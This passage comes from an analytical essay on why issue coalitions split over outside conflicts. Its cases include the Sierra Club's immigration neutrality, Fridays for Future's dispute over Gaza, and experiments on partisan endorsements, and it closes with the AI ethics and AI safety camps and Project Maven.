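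The defeated candidates had one serious grievance, an "urgent election notice" sent to members with their ballots, which warned that outside groups were trying to influence the club. Karyn Strickler, who ran as an independent reformer and did not want to curb immigration, said the notice had damaged every candidate nominated by petition. Some dissidents sued, alleging that the leaders had unlawfully spent club funds on candidates they favoured. The leaders called the claims groundless. They had good reason to tell members about an organised attempt to take over the board, but sending an official notice with the ballots was not even-handed.

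Turnout explains much of the difference between 2003 and 2004. Most members who voted wanted neutrality in every contest on the issue. But the club's open elections exposed it to a takeover, because restrictionists could win seats when few people voted and no candidate raised the subject. Once the leaders drew attention to the dispute, turnout nearly tripled and the restrictionists lost.

### Giving up neutrality

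In April 2013 the board voted unanimously to support a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. In *A Path to the Future*, Chin (2013) and the executive director, Michael Brune, argued that many of these immigrants worked with dangerous chemicals or lived in heavily polluted areas but could not safely speak out. In the club's polls, 90% of Latino voters preferred clean energy to fossil fuels. The club had already opposed the border wall because the government could waive environmental laws to build it.

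The resolution stated that it did not modify the club's underlying immigration policy, but support for citizenship is hard to describe as neutral. According to the club's own history, neutrality ended that year. The board made this decision, whereas members had voted for neutrality in 1998 and 2005. One member commented online that the club had "lost my support". Any wider loss of support did not show in the totals. Mock put membership at more than two million in 2013, and the club counted four million members and supporters in 2019.

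A dispute over Israel tested the club's new approach. In January 2022 Marc Sapir, an 80-year-old Jewish member who supported boycotting Israel, objected to two club trips there. Adalah-New York, a Palestinian rights group, then organised a joint letter with the Movement for Black Lives, Jewish Voice for Peace and others. They argued that the trips gave Israel an undeserved green image and concealed its treatment of Palestinians. The club cancelled the trips on 11 March. Two California legislators and several Jewish organisations objected, and the club reversed its decision on 15 March.

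Chu (2022), the Sierra Club's acting executive director, said the club did not take positions on foreign policy beyond its mission and lacked the knowledge to do so. Days later the club condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as Mondoweiss' *Sierra Club reschedules trip to Israel amid backlash from social justice groups* (2022) noted. The Adalah campaign accused the club of having "disposed of us as soon as your funders threatened", according to The Forward's *Sierra Club reinstates trips to Israel following outcry from Jewish groups*. The most detailed account, Jewish Currents' *Facing Questions About Its Israel Trips, the Sierra Club Falters* (2022), describes political pressure but no threat from a donor.

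Mazin Qumsiyeh, an environmental scientist at Bethlehem University, opposed the trips on environmental grounds, saying that Israel was diverting the Jordan Valley's water and dumping toxic chemicals on Palestinian land, and that visitors to nature reserves would see neither. Qumsiyeh said that any trips that went ahead should include the West Bank, and offered to arrange it. The rescheduled trip included two meetings with Palestinians. In 2023 the club's unionised staff passed a resolution of solidarity with Palestinians with 86% of the vote, according to Mondoweiss' *Sierra Club workers pass historic Palestine resolution* (2023).

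Repeated votes by the members gave the neutrality rule on immigration its authority. Chu announced neutrality on Israel during a quarrel, four days after the club had given one side what it wanted, and by then the club had taken positions on many other subjects. Both sides could see the Israel rule as a way to explain a decision already made under pressure.

### What caused the club's decline

In November 2025 the New York Times reported that the Sierra Club had lost about 60% of the four million members and supporters it had counted in 2019, and had gone through three rounds of layoffs since 2022. Some of the club's managers had written in June that it was in a "downward spiral". The newspaper attributed the decline to the club's expansion into racial justice, labour rights, gay rights and immigrant rights during Donald Trump's first term. Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra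 Club?* (2025), a post on an environmental law blog, accepted this account and concluded that the club "appears to have destroyed itself".

Karpf (2025) rejected this account in *Every generation gets to recreate the environmental movement*. He studies political advocacy and sits on the club's board, so he knows the organisation well but has a stake in defending it. He wrote that the club never stopped campaigning on climate. The incidents in the article were mostly internal, such as higher staff salaries, a badly introduced dispute procedure, and a 2020 blog post criticising the racism of the club's founder, John Muir. Karpf blamed the pandemic for more than half of the club's loss of internal trust, because volunteers who had met in person for years moved to video calls and never fully went back. He also argued that donors rushed to help in Trump's first term, as they had under Ronald Reagan,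 but were less shocked by the second.

Karpf's point about donors means that 2019 is a misleading baseline. Environmental groups had grown quickly under a hostile president, and some of that growth was likely to disappear when the Democrats returned, much as the antiwar movement shrank after 2008. The count of "members and supporters" also includes people less closely tied to the club than paying members, and they are easier to lose. But layoffs began in 2022, so Trump's second term cannot have caused the first of them. Some members may also have left because they believed the club had changed its purpose, even though its climate campaigns continued.

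Karpf imagined a climate movement that had "stayed in its lane" and expected it to be in much the same trouble. A better test would be to compare the club with similar groups that did not broaden their aims, or to ask people why they left. Neither the New York Times nor Karpf offered that evidence. The club may well have lost members because it expanded into social justice, but nobody has shown how many.

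His historical argument is stronger. In the 1960s one director wanted the club to stay out of the fight against pesticides, and dismissed Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* had started it, as "some woman who is not a scientist". Pesticides soon became a central environmental issue. A subject that one generation sees as an outside conflict can become part of the next generation's core demand, so appeals to keep to the original purpose do not settle much.

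### Who speaks for Fridays for Future

Fridays for Future began in August 2018, when the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg stopped going to school on Fridays to protest against inaction on climate change. Its global strike in September 2019 drew several million people. National and local groups organized and ran themselves. The movement had no elected international leadership, but its international social media accounts looked official.

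In *Fridays for Future’s Tweets against Israel* (2023), the German Jewish weekly Jüdische Allgemeine investigated the movement's Twitter account months before the Gaza war began. The newspaper obtained about 1,500 pages of the chat in which activists decided what to post. About 50 people belonged to the group, but fewer than a dozen largely determined the content, and none had been elected. Anyone could suggest a post, and three or four votes in favour were often enough to publish it to almost 150,000 followers. One post in January 2023 declared the climate movement united behind "the Palestinian Resistance" and ended with "Yallah Intifada!", which many readers took as a call for violence against Jews.

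One German activist had initiated at least ten of the posts about the conflict. The German section had expelled him after accusations of antisemitism and insulting behaviour. He denied the accusations, called his treatment racist bullying, and said that his views on Israel were in line with the left worldwide. He was able to keep posting through the international account because the German section had no control over it.

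Abel Rodrigues, a Brazilian member of the chat, disagreed with him and suggested creating a separate page for such posts "instead of taking over a climate account". Rodrigues also proposed a post about an attack in Jerusalem that killed seven people, and others accused him of spreading Israeli propaganda. A Jewish member from Ukraine, who asked to remain anonymous, told the newspaper that anyone who tried to change the group's position would be marginalised. At the end of January, three-quarters of the group voted to post only urgent material about the Middle East for the time being, but nobody could enforce this, and the posts continued fairly often.

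### After 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 200 hostages. Israel's bombardment and invasion of Gaza had killed more than 15,000 Palestinians by early December, according to health officials there. The German section condemned the "unprecedented Hamas terror" the day after the attack.

On 20 October Thunberg posted a photograph of herself with a "Stand with Gaza" sign. Another person in the picture held a placard reading "This Jew Stands With Palestine". Critics noted that the post did not mention Hamas's victims, and Thunberg later clarified that she opposed Hamas's "horrific attacks". Some also saw a toy octopus in the picture as an antisemitic symbol. Thunberg replaced the photograph and said that she had not known of that meaning and that autistic people often use the toy to show their feelings.

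The following week the international Instagram account accused Israel of "75 years of oppression and ethnic cleansing" and the Western media of failing to report how many Gazans were "martyred" each day. Cohen writes in *Climate Change Activist Group Founded by Greta Thunberg Splits Over Pro-Hamas Messages* that the account called Hamas terrorists martyrs. But the passage quoted in The Irish Times' *Pressure builds on German Fridays for Future over Thunberg Gaza claims* (2023) applied the word to Gazans killed by Israeli strikes, and said half of them were children.

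National sections responded differently. Luisa Neubauer, the best-known German activist, wrote that the international organisation did not speak for the national ones and that the German section disagreed with the post. She said the section would have nothing to do with the global accounts until it was sure that a single group could no longer use them for "disinformation and hate". The Swiss section denounced the Hamas attack and affirmed the right of both Palestinians and Israelis to self-determination. The Austrian section also rejected the posts, saying that "no individual people or accounts can speak for the whole movement". The Swedish section, Thunberg's own, condemned "ethnic cleansing of Palestinians" and violence by both Israel and Hamas, according to Stickings, in *Gaza war splits Greta Thunberg's climate movement*.

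Josef Schuster, the president of the Central Council of Jews in Germany, called on the German section of Fridays for Future to change its name and cut all ties with the international movement. Neubauer refused, and in Aussiedlerbote's *Neubauer sticks to the name "Fridays for Future"* she calls dropping the name "symbolic politics" and says a clear position mattered more. Meanwhile Elisa Baş, a spokeswoman for the German section, wrote on her personal account of a "pogrom mood" towards Palestinians in Germany.

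### What the loose structure allowed and prevented

Fridays for Future had no shared rule about who spoke for it, so Thunberg, the international account and every national section could each say what they believed. A Swedish student who went on strike for Gaza and an Austrian student who rejected the slogan could both belong to the movement. Sections could also adapt to their own countries. In a December 2023 Guardian report republished by Mother Jones, Stefan Aykut, a sociologist at the University of Hamburg, said that national debates were "less about the conflict itself" than about each society's own concerns. In Germany, the memory of the Holocaust shaped what the movement could say about Israel.

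The same arrangement made formal expulsion impossible, because the movement had no membership rule to break and no body with the authority to remove anyone. The German section could not expel Thunberg or close the international accounts, and the international activists could not expel the Germans. This probably spared the movement a fight for control like the one at Hiroshima in 1963, but it also meant that no decision could end the quarrel. The German section had to distance itself again after every new post, and outsiders still judged it by the shared name. Neubauer acknowledged after an earlier round that there was "little more we can do than distance ourselves".

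Letting people speak in their own names had worked better in the Spring Mobilization of 1967, which had no official line. An account under the movement's name looks official whatever its members say, so the coalition needed at least one rule about who could use the name.

Local groups had some power over their members, and the dispute broke up several of these groups. Jungle World (2023), a left-wing German weekly, attributes the end of the Bremen group, which came months before the war, mainly to its anti-Israel agitation. After October 2023, activists also left because they thought the German groups were too favourable to Israel. Isabel Paulssen left Ende Gelände, a German group that blockades coal mines, and helped to found Klima4Palästina in November. American peace groups had done something similar over Lebanon in 1982, but unlike Paulssen they had not broken with their old partners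 and could keep marching with them.

The New Arab (2024) reported that the dispute had weakened the mainly white German climate groups, while groups led by people of colour were becoming more prominent. It said that the German Fridays for Future had "all but dissolved", which was an exaggeration. Neubauer had told Table.Media (*Neubauer*, 2023) that the German section was still large, and that the Austrian, Swiss and French activists were close to its position on the war. She also said that the wider international movement took a different position, that many activists in the global South believed the Germans had abandoned their friends, and that the movement risked dividing itself.

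The German section of Fridays for Future lost influence. DW called the antisemitism dispute perhaps the most serious blow to the movement in Germany. But the same report quoted the protest researcher Dieter Rucht, who thought that the potential of both Fridays for Future and the more disruptive Last Generation, which Thunberg did not found, was largely exhausted. German opinion had also been turning against climate policy for a year before the war, so Gaza was one of several causes of the decline.

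By 2025 Thunberg was sailing with a flotilla trying to reach Gaza, while Fridays for Future continued its climate protests (Pascher, 2025, *Wie sehr fehlt Greta?*). Around September that year, the Munich group declared solidarity with Thunberg's position and criticised its own past conduct, and one of its most prominent activists resigned in protest, according to Ground News' *Munich*, a brief summary of a German article. Particle's *Luisa Neubauer Details Panic Attack and Reassesses FFF's Gaza Response*, a summary of a podcast from early 2026, reports that Neubauer considered it a mistake not to have stressed Palestinian suffering more or spoken out more clearly against the repression of pro-Palestinian campaigners in Germany. She did not withdraw her condemnation of Hamas. The German section might therefore have kept more of its members by saying more about Palestinian suffering and the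 repression of campaigners, without changing its view of the attack.

### Thirty activists in Israel and Turkey

In *‘They don’t like us in the global movement’*, Levi, Baran and colleagues (2026) studied how the dispute looked from Israel and Turkey, two national chapters far from the movement's Western European centre. They held 41 interviews with 30 activists aged 12 to 23. They found that the chapters had weak ties to the global movement, meaning loose contacts between people who share a cause but little personal history. Young activists often put local priorities ahead of such ties, especially once a disagreement became personal.

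*Local Political Crises are Breaking the Global Unity of Youth Activism* (Steigman, 2026), a summary from the Hebrew University, describes how the Turkish and Israeli chapters grew apart from their international network. Turkish activists faced police violence and authorities who treated strikes as riots. In November 2021, after an argument in an international chat group where they felt mocked over their national values, they left and renamed themselves "Turkey for Climate". Israeli activists had long faced criticism over their government's treatment of Palestinians. After 7 October, many were pained by what they saw as indifference to Israeli victims and antisemitic language from fellow activists. They no longer identified with Thunberg, but their chapter stayed in the network to keep some influence over it.

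The Turkish case shows that the movement was already fragile before the Gaza war. The Turkish and Israeli chapters both had weak ties to the movement and both felt insulted, yet the Turkish chapter left and the Israeli chapter stayed. Weak ties may make a break more likely, but they don't explain why only one chapter left. The Israeli chapter seems to have stayed because it expected membership to remain useful.

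The study relies on the memories of people who felt badly treated and includes no interviews with the foreign activists they argued with. It also has no chapter with strong personal ties for comparison, so it cannot show that such ties would have held. A sample of thirty activists can show how a break can happen, but not how common such breaks are. The two chapters, in Israel and Turkey, could not represent Palestinian climate activists in Gaza or the West Bank, for whom the war was not a competing priority abroad.

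The climate strikes in the United States also seem to have produced few organisers with ties to other movements. *Shifting Coalitions within the Youth Climate Movement in the US* (Fisher and Nasrin, 2021) surveyed 522 local organisers in three waves and asked which groups they belonged to. The average number of groups per organiser fell from 2.9 in 2019 to 1.7 in April 2020, and the study found no evidence of groups that linked the climate movement to other movements. Over the same period, the organisers' median age rose from 18 to 32 as adult-led organisations reshaped the coalition. Response rates were low, and organisers could name no more than three groups, so the survey may have missed some links. But if few people had trusted friends in both the climate and Palestinian movements, few could have settled a quarrel between them.

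### Climate justice and the case for keeping to climate

In late 2023, Namrata Chowdhary of the climate campaign group 350.org said, "There can be no climate justice without peace." Her group called for a ceasefire and respect for humanitarian law, and stressed that it meant peace on both sides. Asad Rehman, director of the British charity War on Want, went further, telling an event at the UN climate summit in Dubai that the Palestinian struggle was "woven into every struggle for justice". Tasneem Essop, who led the Climate Action Network, a coalition of 1,900 groups, warned that the Gaza war would deepen mistrust between the rich and poor countries on which the negotiations depended.

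de Moor (2024), in *Should a Climate Activist Stand up for Gaza?*, traces these views to different ideas of what the climate movement is for. Some activists regard climate change as a separate threat to human survival, and want to unite everyone who will help to stop it. Others see it as one result of an unjust economic system that also produces war and dispossession, so cutting emissions while leaving the system alone would treat a symptom. On the second view, Gaza belongs inside the core demand. Some activists also point to direct links, such as Israeli control over Palestinian water, which makes Palestinians more vulnerable to a hotter climate.

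There is also a strong practical case for keeping the movement focused on climate. Emissions have to fall quickly, and de Moor notes that this may leave no time to change the whole system first. Aykut argued that the movement mattered most in the countries with the greatest power over emissions, where it had to persuade a wide public. He warned that taking in a new group with its own concerns may drive away another. At an Amsterdam climate rally in November 2023, a man took the microphone from Thunberg and said he had come for a climate protest, not a political view. Rodrigues made the same argument from inside the movement, telling Jüdische Allgemeine that millions had marched "to talk about climate, not about Israel".

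The Swedish section, including Thunberg, replied in December 2023 that the movement had not become political, because it had always been "a movement for justice". That is accurate for many activists, but millions of people had joined strikes whose best-known message was to listen to the scientists. The movement grew quickly partly because it never made people choose between these two purposes. The Gaza war forced that choice on members who had joined in good faith with different understandings of what the movement was for.

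People with the same background did not always take the same side. Sharona Shnayder, a Nigerian-Israeli climate activist who lost friends in the Hamas attack, had been inspired by Thunberg. She said it hurt beyond description that Thunberg at first said nothing about the victims, and that in that moment she felt she might have "no value in this world". Sapir, who had complained about the Sierra Club's trips, was also Jewish, as were the members of Jewish Voice for Peace who signed the letter against the trips. Palestinian environmental organisations boycotted the Dubai summit. For them, keeping to climate meant leaving out the destruction of the place whose environment they were trying to protect.

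Much of the quarrel, however, was about particular posts. 350.org and Greenpeace mourned the dead on both sides and demanded a ceasefire without praising armed resistance or accusing the media of brainwashing. The German section and 350.org were closer to each other on civilian deaths than either was to the "Yallah Intifada" post. A statement like 350.org's would not have settled the disagreement over whether to speak at all, but it would have given fewer people a reason to leave.

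### Sunrise DC and the Climate Justice Alliance

The American organisers named the Sunrise Movement more often than any other group in all three of Fisher and Nasrin's surveys. The movement had faced a similar problem in October 2021, when its Washington DC chapter refused to join a rally for voting rights and DC statehood because three Jewish organisations it described as Zionist were taking part. The chapter asked the rally's coalition to remove them over a conflict unrelated to voting rights in Washington.

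Sunrise's national leadership called the demand antisemitic because the chapter had singled out three Jewish organisations when other coalition members held similar views. The chapter apologised within days. Its choice of groups also undermined any argument that it had applied its opposition to Zionism consistently with its support for indigenous rights. Unlike Fridays for Future, Sunrise had a national body with more authority than its chapters. That body could state the organisation's position once, and the dispute soon faded.

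A coalition can also lose funding over its position on an outside conflict. The Climate Justice Alliance, an American network of community groups, openly linked climate justice to a free Palestine. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency chose it to distribute $50 million in grants to local environmental projects. Republicans in Congress attacked its statements on Israel, and the Biden administration had not released the money when it left office. In February 2025 the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, cancelled the award, citing the alliance's position on Palestine.

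The alliance might have lost the grant anyway, since the Trump administration also cancelled environmental justice grants to groups that had said nothing about Gaza. The delay under Biden is harder to explain this way, which suggests that the statements hurt the alliance even under a friendly government. The $50 million was meant mostly for local projects, so much of the loss fell on community groups that had no part in deciding what the alliance said.

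## Whether taking sides costs support: surveys and experiments

The Sierra Club shrank after it took up other causes, and the German Fridays for Future lost influence after the dispute over Gaza. Nobody can observe how either would have fared had it chosen differently. An experiment gets around this by randomly giving similar people different information, so any difference in their answers probably comes from the information. But people answering an online questionnaire are not deciding whether to march, pay or resign.

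Arguments about taking sides often confuse three outcomes: public support for the policy, trust in the organisation campaigning for it, and members' willingness to stay. De Moor reports that activists who wanted to focus only on climate feared both division within the movement and a loss of public support, though either can happen without the other.

### Adding social policy to climate policy

In the late 2010s, American climate campaigners began linking their demands to jobs, housing and health care, as in the Green New Deal. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020), in *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action*, tested this strategy on 2,476 Americans in June and July 2019. In their conjoint experiment, each person saw three pairs of policy packages with randomly varied contents and chose one package from each pair. Because the contents were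 random, comparing how often people chose packages with and without a given policy, such as a $15 minimum wage, shows how much that policy added to a package's support.

Every social and economic programme tested made a climate package more popular on average. A job guarantee added 12 percentage points of support, affordable housing 11, unionised clean energy jobs 10, the minimum wage 9, free college tuition 8, government-run health insurance 7, and retraining for fossil fuel workers 6. Raising a household's monthly energy bill by $55 instead of $10 cut support by 21 points, a larger effect than that of any programme.

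The effects differed by party. Health insurance and free college attracted Democrats but drove Republicans away, while Republicans were roughly indifferent to affordable housing and the minimum wage. Republicans also preferred a bill with sponsors from both parties to one with only Democratic sponsors. A campaign that needs to win a single vote might accept losing Republicans over health insurance for an overall gain in support. A coalition with conservative member organisations would have more trouble, because the lost supporters would be the people those organisations represent. The organisations could leave even as the policy became more popular.

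The average gains probably overstate the strategy's benefits a little. The published statistics imply that about 1,040 respondents were Democrats and 660 were Republicans, and the weighting corrected for race, age and gender but not party. Respondents also had to choose one of two climate packages, so those who opposed all climate policy could not reject both. A gain of 7 points means that respondents chose a package more often over the alternatives, not that 7% more of the public wanted climate action.

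Supporters of linked causes can reply that they wanted to reach people who did not think of themselves as environmentalists. Health insurance and free college did raise support more among Black and Hispanic Americans than among white Americans. But a higher wage or a cheaper home directly benefits many voters, and a position on a foreign war usually does not. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adding popular benefits to a climate bill but weak evidence on whether a climate group should speak about Gaza.

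### *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden

The scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, for the paper *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) randomly assigned half of 4,260 Americans to read a summary of the endorsement and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design. The analysis covers the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump.

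Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. The larger drop is roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to the bottom fifth. Biden supporters' trust rose by only 0.11 and 0.05, and the 0.05 rise was not statistically significant. The endorsement barely changed participants' views of which candidate was better at handling the pandemic or using science, even though it focused on those subjects.

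Zhang also checked whether people acted on their distrust. Participants could request articles on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, at a time when Delta was spreading. Among Trump supporters, 37.1% of those who had not read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, and the share was 14.2 points lower among those who had.

However, belief in human-caused climate change did not measurably change in either group. Trump supporters could lose a great deal of trust in the journal without changing their minds about a subject it covers. Policy opinion might still suffer later, because an organization has one less way to persuade people who stop reading what it publishes.

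*Nature*'s endorsement may also have reduced Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally. Their ratings of how informed and how unbiased those scientists are fell by 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations respectively. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence for the effect on scientists as a whole.

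Before showing either message, Zhang asked participants how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. If coalitions work the same way, they lose the most support from their first statement on an outside conflict, and those with a long record of neutrality stand to lose the most.

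Zhang's figures probably overstate how much more trust a coalition would lose by speaking than by refusing to speak. An election endorsement is unusually partisan, and the comparison group read about a redesign, not about a journal that had refused to take a side. For a coalition under pressure to speak, the alternative is a visible refusal, which can also reduce trust, as Silver and Shaw found.

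### Israeli opinion after Thunberg's posts on Gaza

Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of how Greta Thunberg's statements on Gaza affected support for climate action. The closest evidence is an Israeli survey from December 2023, commissioned by an environmental association and described in Hayadan's *The damage Greta Thunberg caused to the Israeli climate efforts*. The pollsters asked Jewish and Arab adults how statements by Thunberg and other climate leaders had affected them.

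About 27% of respondents said the statements had reduced the importance they gave to the climate struggle, 8% said the statements had increased it, and 64% reported no effect. About 45% said they now thought less of international environmental groups, and 26% said the same of Israeli groups, even though the statements came from abroad. As in Zhang's experiment, trust fell more than support for the cause, and it fell even for organisations that had not made the statement.

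These are people's own accounts of how they changed, and there is no survey from before the war to check them against. Someone angry with Thunberg may report a negative effect to express that anger. In the same survey, 68% still said the climate struggle was important to them personally. Adi Levy, who runs a sustainability programme at an Israeli college, expected the effect to fade unless the statements continued.

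Concern about the climate remained widespread in Israel. J-Wire's *Israelis united on climate crisis, survey reveals ahead of COP29* reports that 76% of Israelis in a 2024 survey worried about extreme events such as heatwaves and floods, with only a small gap between left and right. Ben-Gurion University's *Climate Survey 2025* (2025) found larger divisions by religion than by politics. Neither result shows that opinion recovered from Thunberg's posts, because the surveys asked different questions. Israelis were also the audience most likely to take offence, and the surveys did not measure how many people elsewhere thought better of the movement for speaking about Gaza, or would have thought worse of it for keeping quiet.

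### German posts about two climate movements

Social media data can show who is attacking or defending a movement, which an average approval rating cannot. Climate Matters' *(Disruptive) Climate Protests and Social Media Polarization* summarises a 2025 study by Meyer, Pröschel and Brüggemann. The study covers about 5 million German-language posts on Twitter, now X, from some 200,000 accounts between January 2022 and June 2023. The researchers compared debates about Fridays for Future with debates about Last Generation, whose protests were more disruptive. They coded the most widely shared posts by hand and used a trained classifier to detect hateful and offensive language.

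Posts about Last Generation drew nearly ten times as much engagement as posts about Fridays for Future. But the debate about Fridays for Future was 71% supportive and 29% opposed, compared with 53% and 47% for Last Generation. If those shares also held for engagement, Last Generation attracted about seven times as much support as Fridays for Future and sixteen times as much opposition. A movement can therefore gain supporters even as opponents make up a larger share of the debate.

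Most of the hostility came from opponents of the protests, who used toxic language twice as often when addressing supporters as among themselves. This gap was twice as pronounced in the debate about Last Generation. Supporters showed no similar rise when addressing opponents. The researchers describe a backlash network of right-wing and conservative users that formed around the disruptive protests. Much of the worsening balance came from new opponents joining in, so the balance alone does not show that Last Generation was losing its own supporters.

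The study cannot show the effect of taking a side on a war, because it compares protest tactics and its data end months before the Gaza posts divided Fridays for Future. *Hearts for Hating Activists* covers a longer period, 2022 to 2025, with about 1,700 TikTok videos by German politicians and 53,000 comments. It also found the most intense attacks in debates about disruptive protest, which drew attention away from climate policy, but it too sorted the debates by type of activism. Researchers could repeat the method for the weeks around 7 October 2023 and check whether accounts that used to share Fridays for Future's posts stopped. That would come closer to measuring departures than an opinion poll, though people who post about politics are not typical of the public, or even of a movement's members.

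### Partisan endorsers of AI regulation

Campaigns on AI have sought endorsers from both sides of politics. The conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Meghan Markle both signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that shows different people the same text with left-wing, right-wing or mixed signatories.

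The closest test is *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies. Each person was randomly assigned one candidate, a Democrat or a Republican who supported making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data centre power. Both Trump and Harris voters favoured candidates who backed liability. Trump voters in Republican states tended to turn against candidates who wanted to limit state laws, though Trump voters nationally did not.

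The institute had campaigned against limits on state laws, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote, as Toscano and Stone partly concede. The experiment also measures how an AI policy affects support for a politician, so a coalition can't learn from it how the politician affects support for the policy. A Republican who gains votes by backing liability could still make Democrats more suspicious of the bill.

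Studies disagree about how much the messenger matters. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans messages about AI's effect on the environment. Messages about harm raised support for regulation and messages about benefits lowered it, while the identity of the messenger hardly mattered. But the messenger seemed to matter in *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a report by the consultancy Engagious on tests in which people recorded their reactions as they listened. Liberals found warnings of catastrophe from the technology executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Respondents nevertheless supported the six policies presented to them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A poorly chosen messenger may therefore fail to convince people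 of a danger without reducing their support for policies to address it.

Party leaders are probably more influential than executives. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023) reports an experiment with 24 policy issues and 48 messages. The positions of Trump and Biden often moved their own partisans more than the arguments did, but they did not make the arguments less persuasive. If a leader's opposition lowered support for a bill by 6 points among the party's voters, an argument that would otherwise raise support by 4 points would still raise it by about 4. The effect of leaders may be weaker outside experiments. Skytte's *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (2025) found that party positions in real news coverage barely changed people's policy views, whereas earlier experiments had mostly used artificial material.

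An endorser's party may also matter more as the parties take clearer positions. *How new issues become polarized*, based on case studies and a survey of 129 state legislators, attributes early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the lack of established party positions. Public opinion has since diverged by party. *Support for AI Development* (2024) found that, on average, Republicans supported developing AI more than Democrats did from December 2024, just after Republicans won the presidency and Congress. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the two parties' supporters viewed AI companies about equally in 2024, but that Democrats had since become much less favourable and Republicans more favourable. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians whose beliefs about AI's economic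 effects lined up with their party preferences.

These surveys track opinion and cannot prove that the election caused the change. They also do not contradict Toscano and Stone, because Republicans can think well of AI companies and still want them to pay for harming children. A campaign for liability may therefore be able to win votes from Republicans who do not distrust the industry.

### Whether members stay

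Researchers have hardly tested whether members are willing to stay, although this largely determines whether a coalition fractures. *What keeps donors with you when things get contentious*, by Morehouse, Harrison and Dong, describes the closest study, a national survey of donors to American nonprofits. Donors who felt that an organisation listened and responded respectfully were more willing to keep supporting it during a controversy, and this feeling predicted support better than financial transparency did. The researchers conclude that how an organisation treats its donors matters more than the position it takes.

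That conclusion fits the Sierra Club's ballots on immigration. But the survey is correlational, and donors who already like an organisation are likely to describe it as a good listener. The survey may also have missed donors who left in anger. Researchers would have to vary both listening and the position taken to compare their effects.

Experiments on the general public are a poor substitute for evidence about coalition members, who usually care more about the issue. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* found that people who cared a lot about an issue resisted party cues that went against their ideology, but moved more quickly when the cue agreed with it. A statement that leaves most of the public unmoved could therefore greatly please some members and be unacceptable to others. But members also have friends in an organisation and have put years of work into it, which may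 keep them there after a statement they dislike.

The members of an issue coalition are organisations, and their leaders can leave without waiting for public opinion to change, as the AFL-CIO's leaders did in September 2001. A coalition of twenty organisations is also too small for a useful experiment.

A large membership group could test whether taking sides loses members by sending randomly chosen members different drafts of a statement, or an explanation of why it would stay neutral, and then tracking renewals for a year. It would have to do this before publishing anything, since a public statement reaches everyone. Leaders may not want to risk provoking a quarrel to measure its effect on membership. Counts of resignations remain the most direct evidence, but they are hard to interpret. For example, most of those who resigned during the Sierra Club's immigration dispute opposed restriction,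 even though the club was neutral at the time.

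## AI ethics and AI safety, 2018–2024

Two groups of researchers and campaigners warned about AI but never formed a lasting coalition. People in AI ethics study harms that automated systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, poor working conditions and the growing power of a few companies. People in AI safety work mainly on preventing future systems from escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. Both groups wanted more outside control over AI companies, so an alliance was possible.

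*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the two groups to different origins. AI safety began with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's philosophical work on machines more intelligent than people, which computer scientists later turned into a technical programme. AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. When a system does harm, safety researchers tend to ask whether its designers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers ask whose interests the objective served. Some of their work overlaps, since both try to make opaque models easier to inspect.

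Many ethics researchers argued that worrying about extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI already harms. Critics with an engineering background answered that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. These complaints were about AI and how to spend scarce resources on it, but the ethics and safety groups also quarrelled over wider issues, including race, wealth and a philosophical movement called effective altruism.

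### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 people from both groups opposed Google's contract for Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone footage for the US Defense Department. In April, Google employees (2018) wrote that the company "should not be in the business of war" and asked it to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. More than 4,000 eventually signed the letter. Asaro, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, cited a news report that more than a dozen employees had resigned.

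Hundreds of academics supported the workers in a letter organised by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known AI safety organisations, reported sympathetically on the protests in *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had recently helped show that commercial face-analysis software often misjudged the gender of Black women, also signed a letter against the project with more than 1,000 other researchers.

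Google decided not to renew the Maven contract. It then published principles that ruled out work on weapons and surveillance but allowed other military work, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021). The campaign had a single demand about one use of AI, so its supporters did not have to agree about superintelligence or American foreign policy in general. Once Google gave way, they had no more work to do together. The lasting break was between some of the workers and the company. Meredith Whittaker, who had clashed with managers over Maven and AI ethics, left Google in 2019.

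### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016, came closest to being an enduring coalition. It brought companies together with researchers and civil society groups. Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member.

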